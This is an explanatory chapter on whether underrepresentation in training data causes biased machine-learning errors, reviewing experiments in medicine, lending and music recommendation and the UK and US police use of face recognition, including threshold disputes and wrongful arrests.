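So far the training data have been fixed. Many systems, such as keyboards, speech recognizers and music services, learn continually from the people who use them, and people can stop using a system that works badly for them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens next. In each round the developer trains the system on its current users, some of them leave, and new ones arrive:

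users next round = users now × (share who stay) + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the system's error rate for that group rises. Suppose each of two groups gains 1,000 new users per round, and the share who leave each round equals the group's error rate. If the error rate is 10% for both, each group settles at 10,000 users, because 1,000 then leave and 1,000 arrive each round. If the error rates are instead 2% for the first group and 50% for the second, the first settles at 50,000 users and the second at 2,000. The second group's share of the training data falls from half to about 4%, so its errors count for even less when the system is trained to reduce average error.

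Its overall error would meanwhile fall from 10% to under 4%. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes this point about Hashimoto's model in general terms. A shrinking group contributes less to overall error, so a developer who watches only that figure may think the system is improving.

Hashimoto and colleagues showed that the process can begin without any initial disadvantage. They simulated two groups of equal size. One rule worked well for both, but the ideal rule for either group alone was no better than a coin toss for the other. The system was accurate for both groups at first. Random fluctuations then left slightly fewer people from one group in the data, and training shifted the rule slightly towards the other group. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. In one example, the data contained hardly any members of that group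 by round 500.

They also worked out when equal treatment is unstable in this way. Suppose a system must give everyone the same number, but the right number is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. Training on equal numbers of people gives 0, which is equally wrong for both. Suppose also that people stay with probability e^(−penalty), where the penalty is the square of the error, and that enough newcomers arrive to hold each group at 1,000. If chance makes the groups 1,010 and 990, the system's answer moves to 0.01. The penalty falls to about 0.98 for the larger group and rises to about 1.02 for the smaller, so the next round has about 1,011 and 989 people. The gap between them has grown by a tenth, and it keeps growing until the system serves mainly one group. The growth would not start if people were less sensitive to errors, or if improving predictions for one group worsened them less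 for the other.

It is harder to show that people really leave a system that works poorly for them. Hashimoto and colleagues built text-completion systems from tweets in African-American English and standard American English, mixed in different proportions. They paid 1,000 people to copy tweets in one of the dialects using a system, and asked whether they would use it again. They then used the answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change. With ordinary training, the median satisfaction for African-American English was 3.7 out of 5 and about 70% would have stayed. Both figures rose with a training method that gives extra weight to large errors. But nobody actually left a service, and the researchers assigned people to a dialect regardless of how they normally wrote.

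In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) have since studied the process in a music service, where the groups are people with mainstream and niche tastes. In their model, the system drives niche users away if the mainstream group's share of users exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on how clearly the available features separate the two groups, and if the groups are distinct enough, both stay whatever their shares. In one simulation the threshold was only 35%, so niche users left even when they made up half of the users.

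They also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial platform. Nearly half of the people who listened mainly to niche music stopped using the platform for at least 30 days, compared with about a quarter of those who listened mainly to popular music. This fits the model, but niche listeners may have had other reasons to leave, such as a catalogue that lacked the music they wanted. They are also a minority in taste, not necessarily in race, language or disability. The process also requires that people can leave, and someone whose photograph is in a police database cannot withdraw from it when the system makes mistakes.

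## When more examples of a group do not help

The simplest way to test whether a shortage of examples causes errors is to remove some or all of a group's examples from a dataset, retrain the system and count its errors about the group. If premise 2 is right, the errors should rise, and if premise 4 is right, putting the examples back should reduce them. Larrazabal and colleagues found such effects in chest X-rays, but later experiments on more varied data often found small effects or none.

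### Removing a group from training

Ceccon and colleagues used seven datasets to test eight combinations of a prediction and a disadvantaged group. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the group's training examples or, in separate runs, changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable. They did not change the test data. In the medical datasets, they counted the presence of disease as the favourable label, because a positive finding leads to treatment.

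They mainly measured the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the system identifies, or 100% minus the false negative rate. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, over ten runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the first column.

| Prediction and disadvantaged group | All data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped |
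|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 9 | 21* | 21* | 55* |
| High income, unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29* | 43* | 63* |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low crime rate, non-white communities | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67* |
| Employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25* |
| Disease on a chest X-ray, women | 1 | 3 | 6* | 9* | 48* |
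| Tumour in a skin photograph, very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16* | 28* |

Removing 80% of a group's examples changed none of these gaps significantly. Removing the whole group widened two of them, both for women, and narrowed one. The one that narrowed was for unmarried people, 7% of whom had high incomes, compared with 45% of married people. A system trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more often, so it correctly identifies more of the high earners among the unmarried (37% instead of 29%). It probably also mistakes more low earners for high earners, but the true positive rate doesn't count those mistakes.

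The choice of measure matters in the skin photographs too. When the whole group with very dark skin was missing from the training data, the gap in true positive rates barely changed. But balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers among people with and without the outcome, went from 1 point better for that group to 3 points worse. That change was significant, so the finding that leaving out a group does little harm is weaker than it appears from the table.

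### False labels and strong proxies

False labels did much more damage. Flipping a fifth of the labels widened the income gap between men and women as much as removing every woman from the data. When the researchers flipped all the favourable labels in the chest X-rays, the system found 3% of women's disease instead of 44%, because each false label had penalized it for recognizing disease in a woman.

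The damage depended on how strongly proxies in the data revealed a person's group. Ceccon and colleagues measured this by how often a system could tell which of two people belonged to the disadvantaged group, where random guessing would score 50%. The score was 99.8% for women in the chest X-rays, but 69% for Black defendants in the reoffending data and 68% for non-white people in the employment data. In the X-rays, the system could apply the false labels to women alone, and men's true positive rate did not fall.

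In the reoffending data, the system could not separate the groups so easily, and the false labels about Black defendants made it worse for white defendants too. Flipping all of them cut the true positive rate from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap only narrowed from 17 to 15 percentage points, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have missed that the system had become nearly useless for both groups.

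To check that proxies were responsible, the researchers removed the features most closely linked to group membership, one at a time. False labels then widened the gap less. Removing proxies can therefore limit the damage from false labels, but it achieves almost nothing where proxies and label bias are already weak, as in the employment data.

### Is it ever better to leave a group out?

Ceccon and colleagues also concluded that when 20% of a group's favourable labels are false, it may be better to omit the group from training. Omission produced a smaller gap than inclusion in six of the eight settings, but the difference exceeded one standard deviation, a measure of how much the results varied between runs, in only one. In that setting, which concerned unmarried people, omission reduced the gap by 13 points, give or take 6. It also reduced that gap by 7 points when all the labels were correct,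 so false labels explain only part of the advantage.

Some of the other differences may be real, since averages over ten runs are steadier than single runs, but they are still unreliable. In the chest X-rays, the separate averages show a gap 3 points smaller with omission (6 against 9), while the researchers' direct comparison shows a gap 3 points smaller with inclusion. The reoffending results conflict in the same way. A hospital that trains one system could not count on omission to help.

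The evidence suggests only that adding people with biased labels may bring no benefit. Including them with correct labels helps more than either including them with biased labels or leaving them out. For women's incomes, the gap was 8 points with correct labels. It was about 21 points when a fifth of the labels were false, and about the same when the training data included no women. Ceccon and colleagues warn developers against using their results as a general excuse to neglect inclusion.

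### Why some groups' shares matter and others' do not

Alloula and colleagues tried to explain why a group's share of the data matters only in some cases. They trained models on handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, then trained them further on mixtures in which a group's share ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The total number of examples stayed the same, so each additional example from one group replaced one from another. If performance on a group did not change as its share rose, the group's own examples were no more useful than other people's, though more data of any kind might still have helped.

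The effects varied widely. When the researchers retrained the whole model, raising a group's share of the training data from 0 to 100 percent changed balanced accuracy on X-rays by less than half a point for groups defined by race or sex, and by about 3 points for groups defined by whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the side. For skin images, the change was about 6 points for sex and 13 for the archive that supplied the picture. In detecting abusive comments, it was about 4 points for comments that mentioned race and 9 for those that mentioned sexual orientation, compared with 1 for groups drawn at random. These comments are about minorities but were not necessarily written by them.

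In all three real datasets, a group's share of the original data did not significantly predict how much its share mattered later. The model's initial accuracy for the group and the frequency of the predicted outcome each significantly predicted this in some datasets but not all.

Alloula and colleagues proposed the "latent separation hypothesis" instead. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer turns that list into a prediction. If the representations of two groups overlap, a rule learned from one group also works for the other. If they lie in separate regions, the network needs examples from both groups to learn what to predict for each.

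In the handwritten digit experiment, the model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even, and the researchers coloured half of the digits red and half green. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the model's representations of red and green digits overlapped. A model that had seen only red digits did about as well on green ones. But digits below five look different from the rest, and the model represented them separately. Leaving either set out of training sharply reduced accuracy on that set. The groups were equal in size, initial accuracy and frequency of even digits, so none of these could explain the difference in results.

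### What the theorem proves

The researchers also proved one direction of the hypothesis. Take two models that use the same representation but learned their final rule from different mixtures of groups. Write A′ and A″ for their balanced accuracies on everyone, and A′(g) and A″(g) for their balanced accuracies on group g. Then

|A′(g) − A″(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A′ − A″|

Here ε limits the separation between the groups. Among people with the same true label, the shares of the two groups whose representations fall in any given region differ by at most ε. At 0 the groups overlap completely, and at 1 they do not overlap at all.

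Suppose ε is 0.02. Each model predicts disease in one region of the representations and no disease in the other. Sick members of the two groups fall into the first region almost equally often, and healthy members fall into the second almost equally often, so each model's accuracy for a group is within 2 points of its accuracy for everyone. If the two models' overall accuracies differ by 1 point, their accuracies for the group can differ by at most 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points.

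By the same reasoning, if ε is 0.02, no model that uses this representation can be more than 2 points more accurate for one group than for the other. The theorem therefore guarantees that shares are unimportant only when the system already serves the groups about equally well. If a system is 20 points less accurate for a minority, ε must be at least 0.2, and the theorem's limit on how much the mixture can change the minority's accuracy is 40 points or more. The theorem also does not prove that shares matter whenever groups are separate.

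Measuring ε is also difficult. Alloula and colleagues compared the groups on each number in the representation separately and averaged the results. Two groups can look alike on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine, so this average can be much smaller than the ε in the theorem. With few examples, the estimate can instead be too large, because chance differences add to the measured separation. In the skin data, where the smallest group had 60 images, even randomly drawn groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart.

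The broader hypothesis therefore depends on experiments. Accuracy for groups with greater measured separation was generally more sensitive to their share of the training data, including when the researchers trained the models from scratch, but each dataset offered only 5 to 11 ways of dividing people or images into groups. In a more direct test, the researchers forced a model to represent different kinds of X-rays more alike, which reduced the separation by about 13%. The mix of groups in the training data then stopped affecting accuracy for the groups, but it had originally changed accuracy by only 1 percentage point, and overall accuracy fell from 79% to 74%.

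The hypothesis gives developers an easy check to run before collecting more data. Two large models trained on more than a million medical images separated the images most strongly by type of X-ray procedure and view. Balancing the data by procedure or view raised accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race did little. However, the racial comparison was only between white and non-white patients, which could hide differences among the many groups classed as non-white.

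### Adding patients from other hospitals

These experiments moved examples around within a dataset. A hospital that wants more minority patients in its data often has to get their records elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, simulated this with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another and tested both versions on 400 patients from the first.

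At one hospital, adding training data from patients at any of the other hospitals improved accuracy for white and Black patients but reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Across the hospitals, neither a rise in a group's share of the training data, nor the number of patients added from that group, nor their similarity to the group's patients at the first hospital significantly predicted a rise in accuracy for the group. The exception was a neural network that reads records as sequences, for which all three predicted gains for Black patients.

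The likely reason is distribution shift. The added patients may differ in age, illness or treatment from the patients the model will assess. Suppose 10% of Black patients die at the first hospital, while the second takes the most serious cases and 30% of its Black patients die. Combining the data would increase the number of Black patients but could make the model predict too many deaths at the first hospital.

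Tan and colleagues measured this kind of error as "mean discrepancy", the difference between the share of a group for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who have it. It limits accuracy, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the average but still count as mistakes:

mean discrepancy = |false positives − false negatives| / n ≤ (false positives + false negatives) / n = 1 − accuracy

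If the model predicts 25 deaths among 100 patients and 10 die, at least 15 of its predictions are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 85%. But a mean discrepancy of zero does not guarantee high accuracy, because a model that predicts 10 deaths, all for the wrong patients, makes 20 mistakes.

Accuracy for minority patients tended to rise when additional data reduced the discrepancy. Part of that link is arithmetic, since both are calculated from the same mistakes. The finding is also hard to use in advance, because a developer choosing a hospital would have to train a model with each candidate's data and test it on enough local patients whose outcomes are known. Still, the finding gives developers a reason to compare outcome rates before combining records, since counting minority patients would not reveal differences in those rates.

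The researchers then tried recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's scores to match the observed frequency of the outcome. They estimated the adjustment using data from another 200 patients. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, before and after recalibration.

| Additional data | Black patients | Patients of "other" ethnicity | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
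| Best choice of source | +4.2 → +3.4 | +6.1 → +8.7 | +2.3 → +2.8 |
| Median source | +0.6 → +1.5 | +1.2 → +0.1 | +0.7 → +2.2 |
| Worst choice of source | −4.1 → −5.9 | −3.4 → −13.0 | −3.4 → +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that well-chosen data and recalibration generally work best together. This held for white patients, who gained in all three rows, but results for the other two groups were mixed, and the worst case became worse. A sample of 200 contains few minority patients, so the recalibration probably reflected the white majority. The choice of hospital mattered more than recalibration in most comparisons.

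Small numbers make all these results uncertain. One of the 12 hospitals had 42 Black patients among 2,529, which implies about seven in a test set of 400. One more correct prediction would raise measured accuracy for Black patients by 14 points. The study could therefore easily have missed a modest benefit from greater representation.

### Gaps with another cause

Some gaps in accuracy persist whatever a group's share of the training data, because underrepresentation did not cause them. Weng and colleagues found such gaps between the sexes in two collections of chest X-rays. In one, the system detected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) more accurately in men even when it was trained only on images of women. In the other, it was more accurate for women. A physical difference between the sexes should have had the same effect in both collections. The researchers suspected that breast tissue obscured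 the lungs, so they cropped the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) traced most of the gap to chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The system gave higher scores to X-rays that showed a drain, whether or not the lung had collapsed. In the first collection, 49.5% of men with the condition had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women, which made the men's cases easier to detect. In the second, 23.0% of men without the condition had one, compared with 14.7% of women, which made false alarms more likely for men. When the researchers made drains equally common among men and women in a test set from the second collection, the gap was no longer significant.

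Adding more X-rays of women to the training data would not stop the system from relying on drains. Teaching it to ignore drains might close the gap between women and men, and would also help untreated patients of both sexes.

*Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues, 2023) also found a gap in accuracy, even though the data were balanced by sex and age. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for people with and without the disease, was 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men. Clinical tests showed little difference in how ill the men and women were. The study had only 432 people, and accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers halved the data, so more scans of men might still have helped.

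Underrepresentation can explain one accuracy gap in a dataset but not another. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) separately varied the balance of patients' sex and age in a large collection of skin images. The gap in accuracy between men and women came mainly from imbalance in the training data. But the system was always most accurate for the youngest patients, even when older patients dominated the data.

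### Simple models, large samples and few rare groups

These experiments may understate how much underrepresentation matters. The results in Ceccon and colleagues' table for income, crime, employment and credit come from logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a single weight. They also tried random forests, which combine many decision trees and can learn more complicated patterns. Without women in the income data, the share of high-earning women correctly identified fell from 54% to 34% with random forests and from 53% to 41% with logistic regression. Alloula and colleagues saw effects up to ten times larger when they trained models from scratch than when they adjusted only the last layer. More flexible systems may therefore depend more on a group's own examples.

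The income data were also large enough that removing 80% of the women still left roughly 2,500. The random forest then identified 52% of the high-earning women, almost as many as before. Only removing all the women did serious harm. This fits the diminishing returns in Rolf and colleagues' formula, but it does not show what happens with 50 or 200 women. The German credit data came closer to that range, since an 80% cut leaves about 30 of its roughly 1,000 people aged 25 or under. But the gap varied so much between runs that only a large change would have been detectable.

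Few of the groups were rare to begin with. The smallest in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments made up 11% of their dataset, and many minorities are a much smaller share of the population. Research on heart scans is more relevant. *A systematic study of race and sex bias in CNN-based cardiac MR* (2022) tested systems that outline the heart's chambers. It scored them by how closely their outlines overlapped with an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match. With no Black people in the training data, the median score was 0.924 for Black people and 0.953 for white people. When Black people made up 25% of the training data, the median was 0.956 for Black people and 0.954 for white people. At 50%, the median for Black people was only slightly higher, at 0.964. Premises 2 and 4 hold in this case. The evidence for premise 3 is weaker, because errors in the medical measurements calculated from the outlines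 showed no clear bias.

In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) studied a more extreme shortage, with 15 Black and 4,221 white people in the training data. They showed the system Black people's scans as often as white people's, which significantly improved the outlines for Black people without significantly worsening those for white people. Repeating scans adds no information, so the original training must have missed information in the 15 Black people's scans. Cropping the images around the heart also reduced the gap, because differences outside the heart had contributed to it. Even for a very rare group, some of the harm from a shortage may be avoidable without new data.

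### The conditions under which group data matter

More examples of a group are likely to reduce errors about it when four conditions hold:

- **The pattern differs.** The same features must point to a different prediction in the group, as the same marker level did in the hospital example, and the model must be flexible enough to learn the difference. A developer can test this by training with and without the group while keeping the total number of examples constant.
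- **The group's sample is still too small.** Training on half of the group's examples gives a rough indication. If errors about the group hardly change, doubling the sample is unlikely to help much.
- **The labels are right.** New examples with the same bias in their labels will reinforce it. Comparing the labels with a second, independent measure of the outcome can reveal the problem.
- **The new people resemble those whom the system will assess.** Records from another hospital or country may have different outcome rates, which can cancel the benefit of a larger sample.

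If one of these checks fails, the money may be better spent on something else, such as correcting labels or measuring something new about each person. The checks require well-labelled examples from the group that were not used in training. Ceccon and colleagues therefore recommend using scarce, high-quality data on disadvantaged groups for testing first. If the error rate is 20%, a developer who tests on 200 people from the group can estimate it to within about 5 or 6 percentage points. Testing on only 40 of them and training on the rest widens the margin to about 12 points, which is larger than most of the effects in these experiments.

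## Face recognition by the police

Police forces use face recognition to identify people, usually by comparing a picture from a security camera with photographs of people they have arrested. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, defines it as a technology that estimates how similar two faces are. Face recognition is useful for testing the argument that underrepresentation in training data causes bias, because its labels are comparatively simple. They record only which photographs show the same person, whereas a label in lending or medicine may reflect someone's biased judgement. The labels can still be wrong, and Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US standards institute NIST, lists photographs of one person filed under two identities as a cause of misleading results.

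### From a photograph to a match

A face recognition system first finds the face in a photograph, then rotates and resizes it so that the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network converts the adjusted image into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called a vector. Developers train the network on photographs of many thousands of people. They adjust it to make pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The trained network can then be used to compare the faces of people who were not in the training data.

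A vector can be thought of as an arrow, and many systems score two faces by the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose two pictures of the same person are typically 20° apart, which gives a score of 0.94, and pictures of different people are 60° apart, which gives 0.50. A threshold of 0.7 separates the two cases. But if the network places pictures of different members of a minority group only 40° apart, those pictures score 0.77 and the system matches them. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would prevent this, but the system would then miss more people whose two pictures differ in lighting, pose or age.

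Too few training examples could crowd a group's vectors together in this way. A network trained mostly on white faces can reduce its penalty by learning to use hair and eye colour, which are less useful for telling East Asian people apart.

False matches also become more likely as the database grows. If each comparison with a stranger has a chance f of exceeding the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, then a search of N photographs has

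chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is one in 10 million, the chance of at least one false match is about 1.8% when searching 180,000 photographs and 85% when searching 19 million. These figures assume that comparisons are independent, which is not true in practice because some people have more lookalikes than others. Even so, the error rate per search measured on a small database can be far lower than the rate on a large one.

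### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did much to raise public concern about face analysis. It tested three commercial systems that classify a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test collections had too few darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, 21% of which showed darker-skinned women. The table gives the share of people each system misclassified.

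| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The companies soon released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, which fits the view that underrepresentation contributed to the earlier errors. But it had also improved the classifier, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new data helped. The study also provides little direct evidence about policing, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognizing who they are.

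### NIST's tests of face matching

NIST tested that second task in 2019. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics* noted that the report confirmed significant differences for some algorithms but advised caution about conclusions from earlier studies such as Buolamwini's.

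False positive rates varied much more between groups than false negative rates, which usually differed by less than a factor of three. In application photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched strangers from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia most often and strangers from Eastern Europe least often, sometimes with a hundredfold difference between countries. In mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for Black and Asian people. Large gaps are not inevitable, since a few of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives when they searched a database.

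### Whether training data are the cause

The best evidence that training data matter comes from algorithms developed in East Asia. NIST found that some Chinese algorithms reversed the usual pattern and had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) had found a similar pattern in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They combined eight Western algorithms into one system and five East Asian algorithms into another. At the low false positive rates that security work requires, each system recognized faces from its own region better.

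The most natural explanation is that developers in China probably train on more Chinese faces, though neither study examined the training data. A developer's location also affects which faces its engineers use for testing and which mistakes its customers complain about.

Experiments that control the training data give weaker support to the idea that underrepresentation causes bias. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained 42 networks on sets with seven different ratios of men to women (*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, 2020). Equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women. Wang and Deng used a training set with about 7,000 people from each of four racial groups (*Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition Using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). When a standard network trained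 on this set judged whether two pictures showed the same person, it was about 96% accurate for white people and 94 to 95% accurate for the other groups. Gwilliam and colleagues found less bias after training on African faces alone than on a balanced set (*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, 2021).

These experiments rule out the simplest version of premise 4, that equal numbers produce equal accuracy. Two groups with the same number of people in a dataset may differ in the quality and variety of their photographs, and one may need more examples than the other to reach the same accuracy. Gwilliam's result suggests that a group's share still matters, but that an equal share is the wrong target. A shortage of minority faces therefore seems likely to be one cause of the gaps in accuracy, but how much it contributes is unknown for most commercial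 systems.

### Testing the British police system

Police in Britain make about 25,000 face searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office, the interior ministry, bought the search software from the German company Cognitec and commissioned a test of it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

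The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search about 180,000 custody photographs. These included roughly 30,000 women and 30,000 men from each of three groups: Asian, Black and white. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any candidate the system returned was a false positive.

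Without a threshold, the system ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But a system without a threshold also returns candidates when the right person is absent. The next table shows the effect of the threshold. The last four columns give the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one candidate.

| Threshold | Volunteers found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
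|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was more than 100 times higher for Black volunteers than for white ones. The difference is statistically significant, but the ratio is unreliable because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as itself, which suggests that the false positives among white volunteers came from a single person. At 0.75, the ratio falls to about 10, but the gap widens from about 5 percentage points to 21.

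The overall rates for Black people also combine different results for women and men. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women but only 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the gap in false positives but created one in missed matches, as the system found 83.0% of Black men compared with 90.5% of white men.

A false positive rate of 9.9% can mean that a large share of the system's suggestions are wrong. Suppose the police make 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.8, and a tenth of these women have a photograph in the database. At the laboratory's rates, the system would find 99 of those 100 women and return only wrong candidates in about 89 of the other 900 searches. For white women, the figures would be 99 and 1, so the system's results would be much more reliable for them than for Black women.

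The database held equal numbers of each group, so these gaps cannot be due to an excess of Black faces to match against. The laboratory did not examine Cognitec's training data, so the test shows that the system worked less well for some groups but not why. The test also used fairly good photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one, so the rates in police work may be quite different.

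### The dispute over the threshold

According to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024 and ministers learned of the bias that October. The public learned of it only in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard just a week earlier, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

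*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match after learning of the bias in September 2024. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

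At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have removed possible matches from about 10,500 of them. Whether the police were right to object depends on how many of those matches were correct, and the published figures do not settle this. If p is the share of searches for people who are in the database, then approximately

share of searches with a possible match = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

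If the change was from 0.8 to 0.9, the 56% result implies that p is about 55%, given the laboratory's rates at 0.8 (99.0% and 2.7%). The share should then have fallen only to about 51% at 0.9, but the police recorded 14%.

The test evidently did not reproduce the conditions of real searches. In real searches, blurred camera images may lower the scores of correct matches, in which case the higher threshold made the police miss many good leads. The much larger database may also produce many more false candidates, in which case most of the lost matches may have been useless. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Checking a sample of the lost matches against the outcomes of the investigations would show which had the larger effect.

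The Home Office and the police council refused to disclose the current threshold. According to the Home Office's summary, the hit rate at the police's setting is over 99%. In the laboratory's test, that hit rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, the range in which the false positive gaps appeared. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of police face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police can reply that missed matches also harm people, since an offender they fail to identify may have more victims.

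### From a match to an arrest

A false match harms someone only if the police act on it. British policy treats a match as intelligence, not evidence. Before the police act on a match, a trained operator must compare the faces, an investigating officer must review the match, and the police must look for other evidence.

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes (Wilding and Booth, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). Milton Keynes is 100 miles away, and he had never been there. Police held him for almost ten hours. Choudhury said the man in the recording looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Thames Valley Police said officers had based the arrest on their own visual assessment after the facial recognition match, but the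 force also told him that bias in the technology might have played a part.

That doesn't show that a shortage of South Asian faces in training caused his arrest. A system equally accurate for everyone would still make some false matches, and officers could have rejected this one by looking more carefully or checking where he had been that day. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, when he was the victim of an attack. The same month, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man it had held for 13 hours after a face recognition match.

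A false match can also corrupt the evidence that is supposed to check it. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches. A face recognition search had matched a poor image from a shop camera to his old driving licence photograph. Police had then shown a set of photographs including his to a security contractor, who picked him out but had seen only the recording, not the theft itself. Because the system selects people who look like the suspect, a witness may well choose the same wrong person. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

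Nijeer Parks, a Black man, spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 after a false match. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The Washington Post counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025. False matches can therefore lead to jail, but these cases are not enough to estimate how often this happens or how much more often it happens to Black people, because police often do not disclose that they used face recognition.

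British records are little better. As of November 2025, two months before Choudhury's arrest, the police council's documents listed no wrongful arrests from database searches. The police inspectorate then examined these searches and published its findings on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, some did too little checking, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that in 2025 the same inspectorate had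 urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches.

### Who gets scanned

The number of false matches in a group depends on how often the police search for its members as well as on the system's accuracy:

false matches per resident = searches per resident × false positives per search

South Wales Police also let officers photograph someone with a smartphone and check the face against a database. In 2025 ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers chose to scan, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting. A minority resident was therefore about four times as likely as a white resident to be scanned. If the system were equally accurate for both groups, minority residents would still suffer about four times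 as many false matches per head. If its false match rate were also three times as high for them, they would suffer about twelve times as many.

The police scanned only 257 adults and 14 children that year, some of them out of concern for their safety. Still, the force acknowledged concerns about disproportionality and is reviewing its approach. More training data would not correct any disproportionality in whom its officers stop.

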